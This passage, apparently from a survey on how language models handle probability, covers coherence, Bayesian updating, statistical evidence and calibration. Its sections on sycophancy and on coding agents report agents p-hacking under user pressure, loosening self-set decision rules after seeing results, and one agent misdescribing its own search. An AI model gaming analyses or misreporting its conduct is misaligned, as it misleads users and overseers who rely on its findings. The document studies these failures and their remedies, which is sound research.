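| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next-word probability | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

Jev's answers vary slightly when someone repeats a question, but this variation alone would produce a distance of only about 0.013. On the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's next-word method gave similar probabilities to "is it X?", the distance was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's method. Jev's advantage therefore doesn't come from answering close to 0 or 1, where there is little room for a gap.

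Jev did worse when its credences in three labels had to sum to 1. Its average credence in a single label was 0.38, so the three credences summed to 1.14 on average, and they summed to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's next-word probabilities summed to too little. They averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", so at those prices someone could have bought a one-dollar bet on each statement for about 53 cents in total and been certain to collect a dollar.

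Qwen's two sets of probabilities came from the same model but were off in opposite directions, so some of the incoherence comes from the method used to obtain them. Wording may explain some of it too. "Not X" and "Y or Z" mean the same thing in this test, but Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation gap. Whether logic or wording is at fault matters to a developer trying to fix the incoherence, but much less to someone acting on the probabilities. We can't assume the Qwen figures are typical of language models, because Qwen ran without step-by-step reasoning, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule for a claim and its negation almost perfectly.

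When the options are mutually exclusive, a developer can avoid much of this problem by asking one multiple-choice question, because Jev's probabilities for the options then always sum to 1. But its multiple-choice and yes-or-no probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average, so a threshold chosen for one format is unsafe to use with the other.

### How far evidence moves a model

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured whether models revise their credences as Bayes' rule requires. In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each name before the evidence, the probability it gives to each name afterwards, and the probability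 it gives to the sentence of evidence when it already knows the name. For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they compared

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

Under Bayes' rule, these two quantities are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and preceding conversation in ten subject areas.

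All the models scored above zero, and larger ones generally scored higher. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.48 and the largest Qwen 2.5, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 0.74. The correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size was 0.906. These were all base models, trained only to predict text, so the result may not carry over to the much larger, fine-tuned models that people use. In an earlier study, Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, using a measure of error instead of a correlation.

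A correlation also doesn't measure how far the credences move. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore report the slope of observed against expected updates, which should be 1. It was below 1 for every model and 0.48 for the largest Qwen. With that slope, the doctor's credence would rise from 0.30 to 0.46 after the test, instead of to 0.63. About a quarter of that Qwen model's updates also went in the wrong direction.

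Why the models under-update is unclear. Imran and colleagues found that slopes were lower where the evidence sentences were less probable, and these sentences were far less probable than the names. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from comparing long, unusual sentences with short names. Both sides of the comparison also come from the model, so a model that wrongly associates Shakespeare's readers with a preference for social observers could still score perfectly if its updates were consistent with that error.

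*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) removed this second difficulty by using games in which the correct update is known. In one, a language model repeatedly plays a two-action game against an opponent who is one of two types, each with its own probability of choosing action A. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 20%, each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the first type by 4, regardless of the round. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the hidden fact (here, the opponent's type) from a language model's internal activations.

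The beliefs that probes recovered from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B at first followed Bayes' rule better than the beliefs the models stated. But the coherence coefficient of the recovered beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10, and by turn 3 in a poker game and in a game of guessing a secret word and a hidden player. For Llama in the two-action game, the slope started near 1 and then fell, so late evidence counted for less than early evidence. Some of this could be because the probes compress credences near 0 and 1, where credences should end up after many rounds. But the coherence of the stated beliefs, which were measured without a probe, also decayed. If the same happens in ordinary use, a lab result that a doctor mentions late in a long exchange will change the model's beliefs less than it should.

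Models also change their confidence in response to irrelevant evidence, which should have no effect. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with passages that belonged to other questions. On school science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell from 0.925 with no passage to 0.861 with an irrelevant one, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 70%. GPT-3.5's confidence fell from 0.851 to 0.714 and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. The pattern was the same on trivia, but on arithmetic problems GPT-3.5's confidence rose slightly.

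This is not quite a test of Bayes' rule, because the confidence refers to whatever answer the model gives, and the passage may change that answer. In one illustration, a passage about flat tires changes the model's answer to a question about animal cells from "mitochondria" to "tire", which it gives with a confidence of 0.1. The prompt also presented the passage as evidence, which gave the model some reason to look for a connection. GPT-4o answered only 200 questions per dataset, so its drop in accuracy amounts to six questions. The drop in GPT-3.5's accuracy is harder to justify, since an unrelated passage removes no information the model already had.

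### Updates that follow the prior or the user

A system can change its credence by a plausible amount for a bad reason, such as interpreting any new evidence as support for what it already believed. In a single case, this is hard to distinguish from honest updating, because the evidence may really support the first impression. It is easier to detect over many cases, because the martingale property implies that the starting credence should not predict how the credence changes.

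He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a regression. They took a model's credence at one step of its reasoning as the prior, subtracted it from the credence at a later step to get the change, and fitted

change = slope × prior + constant + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope of a linear regression of the update on the prior. If it is zero, the prior does not linearly predict the update. If it is positive, high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. At a slope of 0.10, the predicted change per step is 0.04 higher for a credence that starts at 0.9 than for one that starts at 0.5.

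They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate language model read the reasoning and rated the credence expressed at each step. The models had either no special instructions, instructions to think critically, or instructions to stick to their first view. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for the contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 with no special instructions to 0.072, a difference well within the margin of error. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, no slope differed significantly from zero,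 though these estimates were noisier.

Noise in the ratings does not easily explain the positive slopes, because when the judge accidentally overrates a prior, the next rating tends to be lower, which reduces the slope. But a positive slope does not necessarily mean that the reasoning is faulty. A model whose initial credences are too cautious would predictably become more confident as it worked through a problem, and that increase might be justified. The score also fails to detect some violations. A model that raised every credence by 0.1 would have a slope of zero even though its updates were entirely predictable.

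On forecasting questions, set-ups with slopes further from zero made less accurate forecasts. At a slope of 0.04, they did worse than always answering 50%. He and colleagues could not show the same link for paper acceptance, and suggest that acceptance decisions are themselves noisy. They describe the forecasting link as causal, but their evidence is a correlation across set-ups, with controls for the model, prompt and type of reasoning.

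Deference to the user raises a similar problem. If a user says "I believe the negotiation will succeed" and the model's credence goes up, the model may be flattering the user or may be treating the opinion as evidence, which it often is. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two by asking for the same probability with three prompts. The first contained only the evidence, the second added that a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and the third attributed that belief to the user instead. Any additional shift when the belief is the user's rather than the third person's counts as sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

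Across predictions about conversations, moral judgments and judgments of what a culture finds acceptable, all six models with reported shifts moved further in response to the user's opinion than to a third person's. The extra shift in log odds was 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A shift of 0.62 raises a credence of 0.63 to 0.76, while a shift of 0.07 raises it to 0.65. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.32 in response to the third person's opinion, four times its extra shift for the user, so much of what would have counted as sycophancy in an ordinary test was a response to anyone's opinion.

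The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than the third person. That is reasonable when the question is about a stranger's negotiation, but patients who think they are having a heart attack have felt the pain, so a model should take their opinion more seriously than a bystander's.

Atwell and colleagues also computed what each model's credence should have been. They asked the model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome did or did not occur, then applied Bayes' rule. A shift towards the user's view raised the error when the model had already overshot this figure and lowered it when the model had fallen short. The improvement in the second case is accidental, so a lower error does not show that a model has stopped deferring. The calculation also does not count the user's opinion as evidence, so a model that gave that opinion sensible weight would be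 scored as wrong.

### Training for coherence

In an early attempt to train for coherence, Betz and Richardson (*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, 2023) trained small language models from scratch on an artificial language for putting 200 objects in order. Even models trained on consistent texts had incoherent credences, so incoherence can arise without contradictions in the training data. Further training on text the models had generated made their credences more coherent and helped them revise those credences roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

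Atwell and colleagues trained their smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, to prefer answers that agreed with Bayes' rule applied to its own probabilities. Training one version on 600 of its most consistent answers reduced the extra shift for the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had mostly learned to defer to other people as well. When the researchers asked each question five times, training increased the total shift. Training a second version to choose the more consistent of two candidate answers reduced the total shift under both procedures.

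Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models to better satisfy the martingale property. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers add no new information about the question, so under the martingale property the model's probabilities should stay the same on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, they drifted for about five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned this model and OLMo-3-7B so that the probabilities for early answers matched those for later ones, and drift fell sharply in both.

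Accuracy hardly changed. The trained Llama, with one sampled answer added to the prompt, scored 78% on a test of common sense, the same as the original model asked directly. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.246 to 0.123 on a general knowledge benchmark but rose from 0.125 to 0.194 on a school science benchmark. With five sampled answers in the prompt, the science error fell to 0.085. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

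The accuracy argument predicts results like these. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 in a true claim and 0.3 in its negation, so its squared errors sum to 0.10. Lowering the first credence to 0.7 makes the pair coherent but raises the error to 0.18, while moving to 0.8 and 0.2 reduces it to 0.08. Joyce's theorem guarantees that some coherent pair has a lower error, but training may produce a different one. Training for coherence does reduce the incoherence it targets, at least in small models, but researchers have to measure separately whether the answers also improve.

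### Objections to coherence as a standard

A model that assigns credence 0.99 to a lethal drug being safe and 0.01 to it being unsafe is coherent, so passing a coherence test is only weak evidence that a model's answers are right. Any program can make probabilities sum to 1 by dividing each by the total, without learning anything about the world. Coherence therefore has to be combined with a sensible prior and with checks against outcomes. Failing a coherence test is still good evidence that something is wrong, and the test can be run before outcomes are known. Exactly one of Jev's three labels always applied, so its credences in them should have averaged 1/3. Their average of 0.38 revealed a bias without any correct answers for comparison. Coherence tests are most useful for forecasts and moral questions, where correct answers come late or never.

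Full coherence is also out of reach for any reasoner with limited time. Three hundred yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the axioms constrain the credences in all of them. No known method can quickly check an arbitrary list of credences for coherence. The axioms also require credence 1 in every logical truth, so a mathematician who sensibly gives an unproved but true theorem a credence of 0.7 violates them. An ideal Bayesian would not need step-by-step reasoning, but real reasoners do because they don't immediately see everything that follows from what they know.

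This is a reason not to demand perfect coherence, but developers can still measure how far a system falls short of it. They can check the few related claims a decision depends on, as Li and colleagues did with their ten questions. The check has to include the claims that will be used together, since Jev's credences fitted together much better in pairs than in threes.

The most serious objection to the experiments is that a probability elicited by a prompt may not be a stable belief. Qwen's two readouts conflicted, and in Sobotka and colleagues' games, the models' stated beliefs differed from those recovered by probes. Neither kind of belief reliably determined the models' actions. In about 95% of cases in the two-action games, the model would have earned more by acting on the belief recovered by the probe than it did by its own play.

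Two beliefs can have the same probability but differ in stability. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They considered the other claims a model does not reject, and measured a belief's stability as the fraction of those claims that the model can take as given and still hold the belief. They used probes to read these probabilities from the activations of 12 models, for claims about cities, medicines and word meanings. The probabilities were close to coherent, but in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs changed more than stabler ones with similar probabilities when a user repeatedly challenged them.

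Atwell and colleagues answer such worries by treating a stated probability as a commitment in behaviour, regardless of what produces it. This is enough for judging a product like Jev, where people act on the number itself, but it does not show that the number will be the same tomorrow or in a longer conversation. A hospital that relies on a stated 0.63 should test how much the figure changes when a doctor rephrases the question, pastes in an unrelated note or mentions what he expects to find.

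## How much a study or a small dataset shows

The doctor's move from 0.30 to 0.63 relied on the test being positive in 80% of people with the heart condition and 20% of people without it. Those figures have to come from a study, and a model that reads the study or analyses the data itself has to judge how far to trust them. That depends on how many people took part, how the researchers chose and compared them, whether the new patient resembles them, and how many analyses the researchers tried before reporting this one.

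### Sample size, design and scope

If 16 of 20 people with the condition tested positive, the estimate is 80%, but its 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%. Such intervals contain the true figure in about 95% of studies, if the sample differs from the population only by chance. If 1,600 of 2,000 people tested positive, the interval is 78% to 82%. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many people. If both of the doctor's figures came from groups of 20, the posterior could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.83 across the two intervals.

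Researchers often report a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, were true. By convention, they call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. Suppose 60% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients recover. With 40 patients in each group, p is 0.37, and with 1,000 in each it is below 0.0001. The smaller study's 95% confidence interval runs from 12 percentage points worse to 32 points better, so the study does not show that the treatment fails. Reducing results to "significant" and "not significant" is a common error, which McShane, Gal and Duhachek call "dichotomania".

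A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. If doctors gave a drug to their healthier patients, more records will produce a narrower confidence interval around the wrong figure. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so any other difference between the groups is due to chance, which the p-value takes into account. In an observational study, researchers have to measure and adjust for whatever else separates the groups, and they may miss something. A model that reads "patients who took the drug recovered more often" should not conclude that the drug helped until it has information about how those patients came to take it.

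A result also applies most directly to people like those studied. "The drug reduced pain in 40 men over 60" supports "the drug reduces pain" only if women and younger men respond in the same way, which is a further inductive assumption. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for current ones. But the newer models tested tended to do worse than the older ones, so there is little reason to assume that later releases fixed the problem without anyone working on it.

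### Weighing results from several experiments

A reader usually has several studies to weigh, some stronger or more relevant than others. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this task, built from published biological data. Each item gives a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells, and up to 16 results from related experiments. The model states a probability that the hypothesis is true, and the researchers compare it with the result of a direct experimental test that the model has not seen. The 96,000 training items and 6,000 test items cover the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants linked to human traits. Half of the hypotheses in each area are true.

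Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.752 and 0.737. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores (the average squared difference between probability and outcome) were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

Some of this may come from models starting with a low probability, which could be sensible outside the benchmark. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were true, which is not the case in the underlying data. However, telling models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration only modestly and made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

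The models also overreacted to individual results. When Qwen3 answered without step-by-step reasoning, its log odds changed about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. The two frontier models overreacted less. Imran and colleagues instead found updates that were too small, but they compared each update with the model's own probabilities for the evidence, whereas Igoe and colleagues compared it with what experiments showed. On the drug hypotheses, every model gave too little weight to results for other drugs that work by the same mechanism. Both frontier models gave too much weight to summaries of the whole genome, which are only indirect evidence about the hypothesis.

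Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 on the task with a proper scoring rule. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an area under the curve of 0.820. When they trained it on two areas and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. The model had learned how confident to be in general, but it still needed knowledge of the particular field to rank hypotheses.

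This benchmark counts a hypothesis as true if one experiment passed a fixed threshold. For the drug hypotheses, the threshold includes an adjusted p-value below 0.05, so a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect counts as false. The model receives the evidence as structured summaries, so it could do well here and still fail to notice that a study had no control group. Igoe and colleagues leave the assessment of methodological notes to later work.

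### The number of analyses tried

When a null hypothesis is true, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of giving a non-significant result. For twenty independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance that all are non-significant is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. Someone who sees only the significant result will think it had a 5% chance of arising by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, reduces the chance of any false positive to just under 5%.

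In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, a language model that can write and run programs, a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether the data contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code ran every pairwise correlation and group comparison and reported the strongest result, which was that people with more education had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). Even ten unrelated variables would make 45 pairs to test, and if those tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value of 0.019 or lower 58% of the time.

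An analyst who runs a single test may have chosen it after looking at the data, so counting tests is not enough. If the data had looked different, the analyst might have picked another outcome, excluded other people or adjusted for other variables. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

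### What agents report under pressure to find something

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's intelligence from their integrity. Intelligence covers choosing and using sound methods, while failures of integrity include motivated reasoning and p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one comes out significant. Several experiments in 2026 tested coding agents for failures of integrity.

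Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured at six and twelve months. The prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let the agent explore the data freely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four agents tested was 98%. Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would give a significant result 60% of the time, so rates near 90% suggest that agents also searched through subgroups or different ways of running the regression.

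The request in that experiment invited selection, as many real requests do. Bertran and colleagues varied the request across 4,946 runs in which four models analysed three datasets, always estimating the same specified quantity. The prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. Between those extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on one dataset and 66 on another. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made a modest difference. Another model audited the transcripts and rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive prompt, compared with 23% of those with a neutral one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the prompts but did not eliminate it.

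It is less clear whether a stated belief is enough to change an agent's results, because two experiments on the same survey data produced conflicting findings. Both examined whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a belief for or against immigration and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. A gap of 0.8 points remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection. Among human researchers with opposing views, the gap on the original data was 2.8 points.

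In one pair of runs, agents assigned opposite beliefs found almost the same negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to other differences between countries and added controls. Confounding was a legitimate worry, but only the agent whose assigned belief conflicted with the estimates raised it.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, told Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimates barely changed. Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement with Miao and colleagues, who made each agent fit 100 statistical models over ten rounds and report one. In that study, agents given opposite beliefs had nearly identical results in the first round,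 but their results diverged in later rounds, and the choice of which model to report widened the gap. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every model an agent ran, so that choice could not affect their figure. They also compared agents given a belief with agents given none, which is a smaller contrast than between opposite beliefs, and they used newer language models. Gunsilius and colleagues likewise find that the latest models appear to resist this kind of steering.

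An explicit instruction to look for support had a much larger effect on one agent. Alizadeh and colleagues asked both agents to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs out of 20 concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Instruction to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
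| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little between the neutral prompt and the instruction to select. The share that were significant in the predicted direction rose from 19% to 26%, which is within the margin of error. But the agent drew a different conclusion from them, which Alizadeh and colleagues attribute mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code often specified in its plan what would count as support, such as four of six coefficients being negative and significant. With the instruction to select, 12 of the 20 plans contained no such rule, and Claude Code found support in at least ten of those 12 runs.

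That explanation is incomplete. A total of 18 runs found support, so at least six of the eight runs that stated a rule must have found it. In three runs, the agent loosened its criterion, for instance by adopting a more lenient rule after seeing the results. A rule that an agent writes for itself seems to offer little protection when the user has asked for a particular answer.

### Which remedies still work

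Human scientists limit p-hacking by registering a plan before they see the data. This works for an agent too if the plan is complete. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that specifying the whole analysis in the prompt removes selection among analyses, but also much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. A partial plan still leaves the agent many choices. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate in every run, and Miao and colleagues did so in a follow-up test, but prompts or assigned beliefs still changed the results. The plan should also cover exclusions, control variables and the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, and whoever sets that rule should hold the agent to it.

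Registering a plan is also a safeguard only if nobody has already run the analysis. With public data, human researchers could cheat by registering a plan after trying it, but each attempt took time. One run by Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a user could try 100 plans for $168 and register the one that gave the desired result. The answer may also be in the agent's training data. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents repeated the published result of the referee study from training instead of analysing the data.

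Another remedy is to report every analysis. Readers can't rely on spotting a selected analysis from the final report. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports by Miao and colleagues' agents, and most of the human reviewers agreed for 31 of the 40 they checked. Jessica (2026) notes in the blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that agents have made it trivial to turn any paper into a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable variant and shows the spread of results. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 variants for the immigration question. About 71% gave a negative estimate, but the middle 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one.

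They propose reporting an m-value alongside the p-value. The m-value is twice the share of variant analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one, on the same side of the distribution. One human team's estimate was more than 12 standard errors below zero, but its m-value was 0.03, so few reasonable analyses gave a result that extreme. The whole comparison cost about $100. Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which agents supply the variants, since adding agents with more extreme views makes extreme results look ordinary. It also measures how unusual an analysis is, not whether it is right. If most analysts overlook the same confounder, an analysis that adjusts for it will look suspicious.

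Full reporting must also include the runs a user threw away. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. But a complete log of one run contains no record of 99 others that the user deleted, so someone other than the user would have to keep the logs.

A holdout set is data that the analyst does not touch until the search is over. It helps to separate real improvements from patterns peculiar to the sample, without requiring anyone to count the analyses. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) let agents search for better ways of combining forecasts, logged the search, and evaluated the resulting methods on held-out data. The protection weakens if the agent can consult the holdout set during the search. If it tries 1,000 useless diagnostic rules on 400 held-out patients, half of whom are ill, the rules will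 average 50% accuracy, but the best will score about 58% by chance. Holding data back also leaves less for the search, which is a greater drawback when the dataset is small.

Agents sometimes try to correct for the number of tests themselves. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this does not restore valid p-values, because the agent decides which tests to count after seeing the data. They propose a correction that would be impractical with human analysts, which is to reset the agent and have it repeat the analysis on random subsamples of the data. Some subsamples will favour the original analysis, giving a p-value at least as small as the one reported, and the rest will not. If the agent chooses the same analysis in a fraction a₁ of the favourable subsamples and a₀ of the others, the corrected value is

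p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.03, and chooses the same analysis in 60% of favourable subsamples but only 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.194), or 0.085, which is no longer significant. If it had chosen that analysis equally often in both, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03. In simulations, the method brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

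Repeated runs can also show that an agent's account of its own conduct is wrong. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On minimum wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one analysis throughout.

The correction takes hundreds of runs, and the agent must behave similarly on small and large samples and return to the same analysis reasonably often. It may not return often enough if the request is as open as "find me something interesting". The method also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data and did not revise it afterwards. If a user reads the first result and asks the agent to try again without the outliers, the user has made part of the selection, and resetting the agent cannot reproduce that part.

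## Calibration and how it is measured

Calibration compares credences with outcomes, so unlike coherence it can catch a model that is consistently sure that a lethal drug is safe.

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gave the usual definition of calibration, using the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is well calibrated if, over a long run of forecasts, it rains on about 30% of the days for which he put the chance of rain close to 30%, and the same holds for every other value he uses. A single rainy day after a 30% forecast doesn't count against him, and the definition doesn't require anyone to know the "true" probability of rain on a particular day. For a model that answers questions, calibration means that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right, whether the confidence comes from the model's next-word probabilities or from a number it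 writes out.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis against the proportion of claims that came true on the vertical axis. Few forecasts share the same value, so researchers usually sort them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plot one point per bin. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal.

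Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right. On a reliability diagram, its point is 20 percentage points below the diagonal. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 61% to 79%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But if the model had stated 75% confidence, the same 70 right answers would have been no evidence of miscalibration.

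The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. If bin b contains n_b of the N forecasts, it is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |proportion true in b − average confidence in b|.

In the example there is only one occupied bin, so the error is 0.20.

The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 80% confidence to another 100, of which 60 are right. With a separate bin for each confidence value, the error is 0.20. If one wide bin holds all 200 answers, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, so the error is zero. Merging bins can never raise the error, because it only lets gaps in opposite directions cancel.

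Very narrow bins can make a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 50% to 30 events, the proportion that happen will differ from 50% by about 7 percentage points on average, purely by chance. Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bins, the number of forecasts and the error that chance alone would produce.

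### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score avoids bins because it averages the squared error of each forecast separately, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The model with 70 right answers at 90% confidence scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. With 70% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Assigning 50% to every claim would also score 0.25, so the model's overconfidence cancelled the benefit of being right more than half the time.

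Because it uses squared error, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster's credence is q and she reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q, so she gets the best expected score by reporting her actual credence. Log loss, the measure in Solomonoff's guarantee, is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors more severely. Giving 1% to something that then happens produces a log loss of 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and giving it 0% produces an infinite loss, while the Brier score never exceeds 1. Because proper scores encourage honest reporting, developers also use them as training rewards.

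The expected calibration error is not proper. A forecaster who knows which days will be wet can get a perfect calibration error by hiding this knowledge and stating the overall frequency of rain every day. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a case like this to show what calibration leaves out. They split the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

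The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. The refinement score is the average variance of outcomes among cases with the same forecast. For the overconfident model, the calibration score is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 and the refinement score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which add up to 0.25.

Suppose it rains every other day. The table compares three ways of forecasting this.

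| Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher credence to true claims than to false ones. Discrimination is measured by the area under the ROC curve, which for him is 0.5, the same as for guessing. The forecaster who says 75% and 25% is miscalibrated but much more useful. Similarly, since 100 of the hospital's 400 patients were ill, its model could give every new patient a probability of 0.25. If the proportion stayed the same, the model would be calibrated, but doctors couldn't use it to decide which patients to treat.

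Models can also have the opposite fault. In Igoe and colleagues' test, the two frontier models ranked biological hypotheses fairly well but gave them probabilities that were generally too low.

Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a model's 90% answers have been right 70% of the time, its users can treat 90% as 70%. Foster and Hart prove that a version of this works even when the weather follows no stable pattern. Each day, the forecaster replaces the original forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this reduces the Brier score by at least the calibration score, and it requires no knowledge of meteorology. Poor discrimination can't be repaired this way, because assigning a new probability to a group of cases doesn't separate the ones that will turn out differently.

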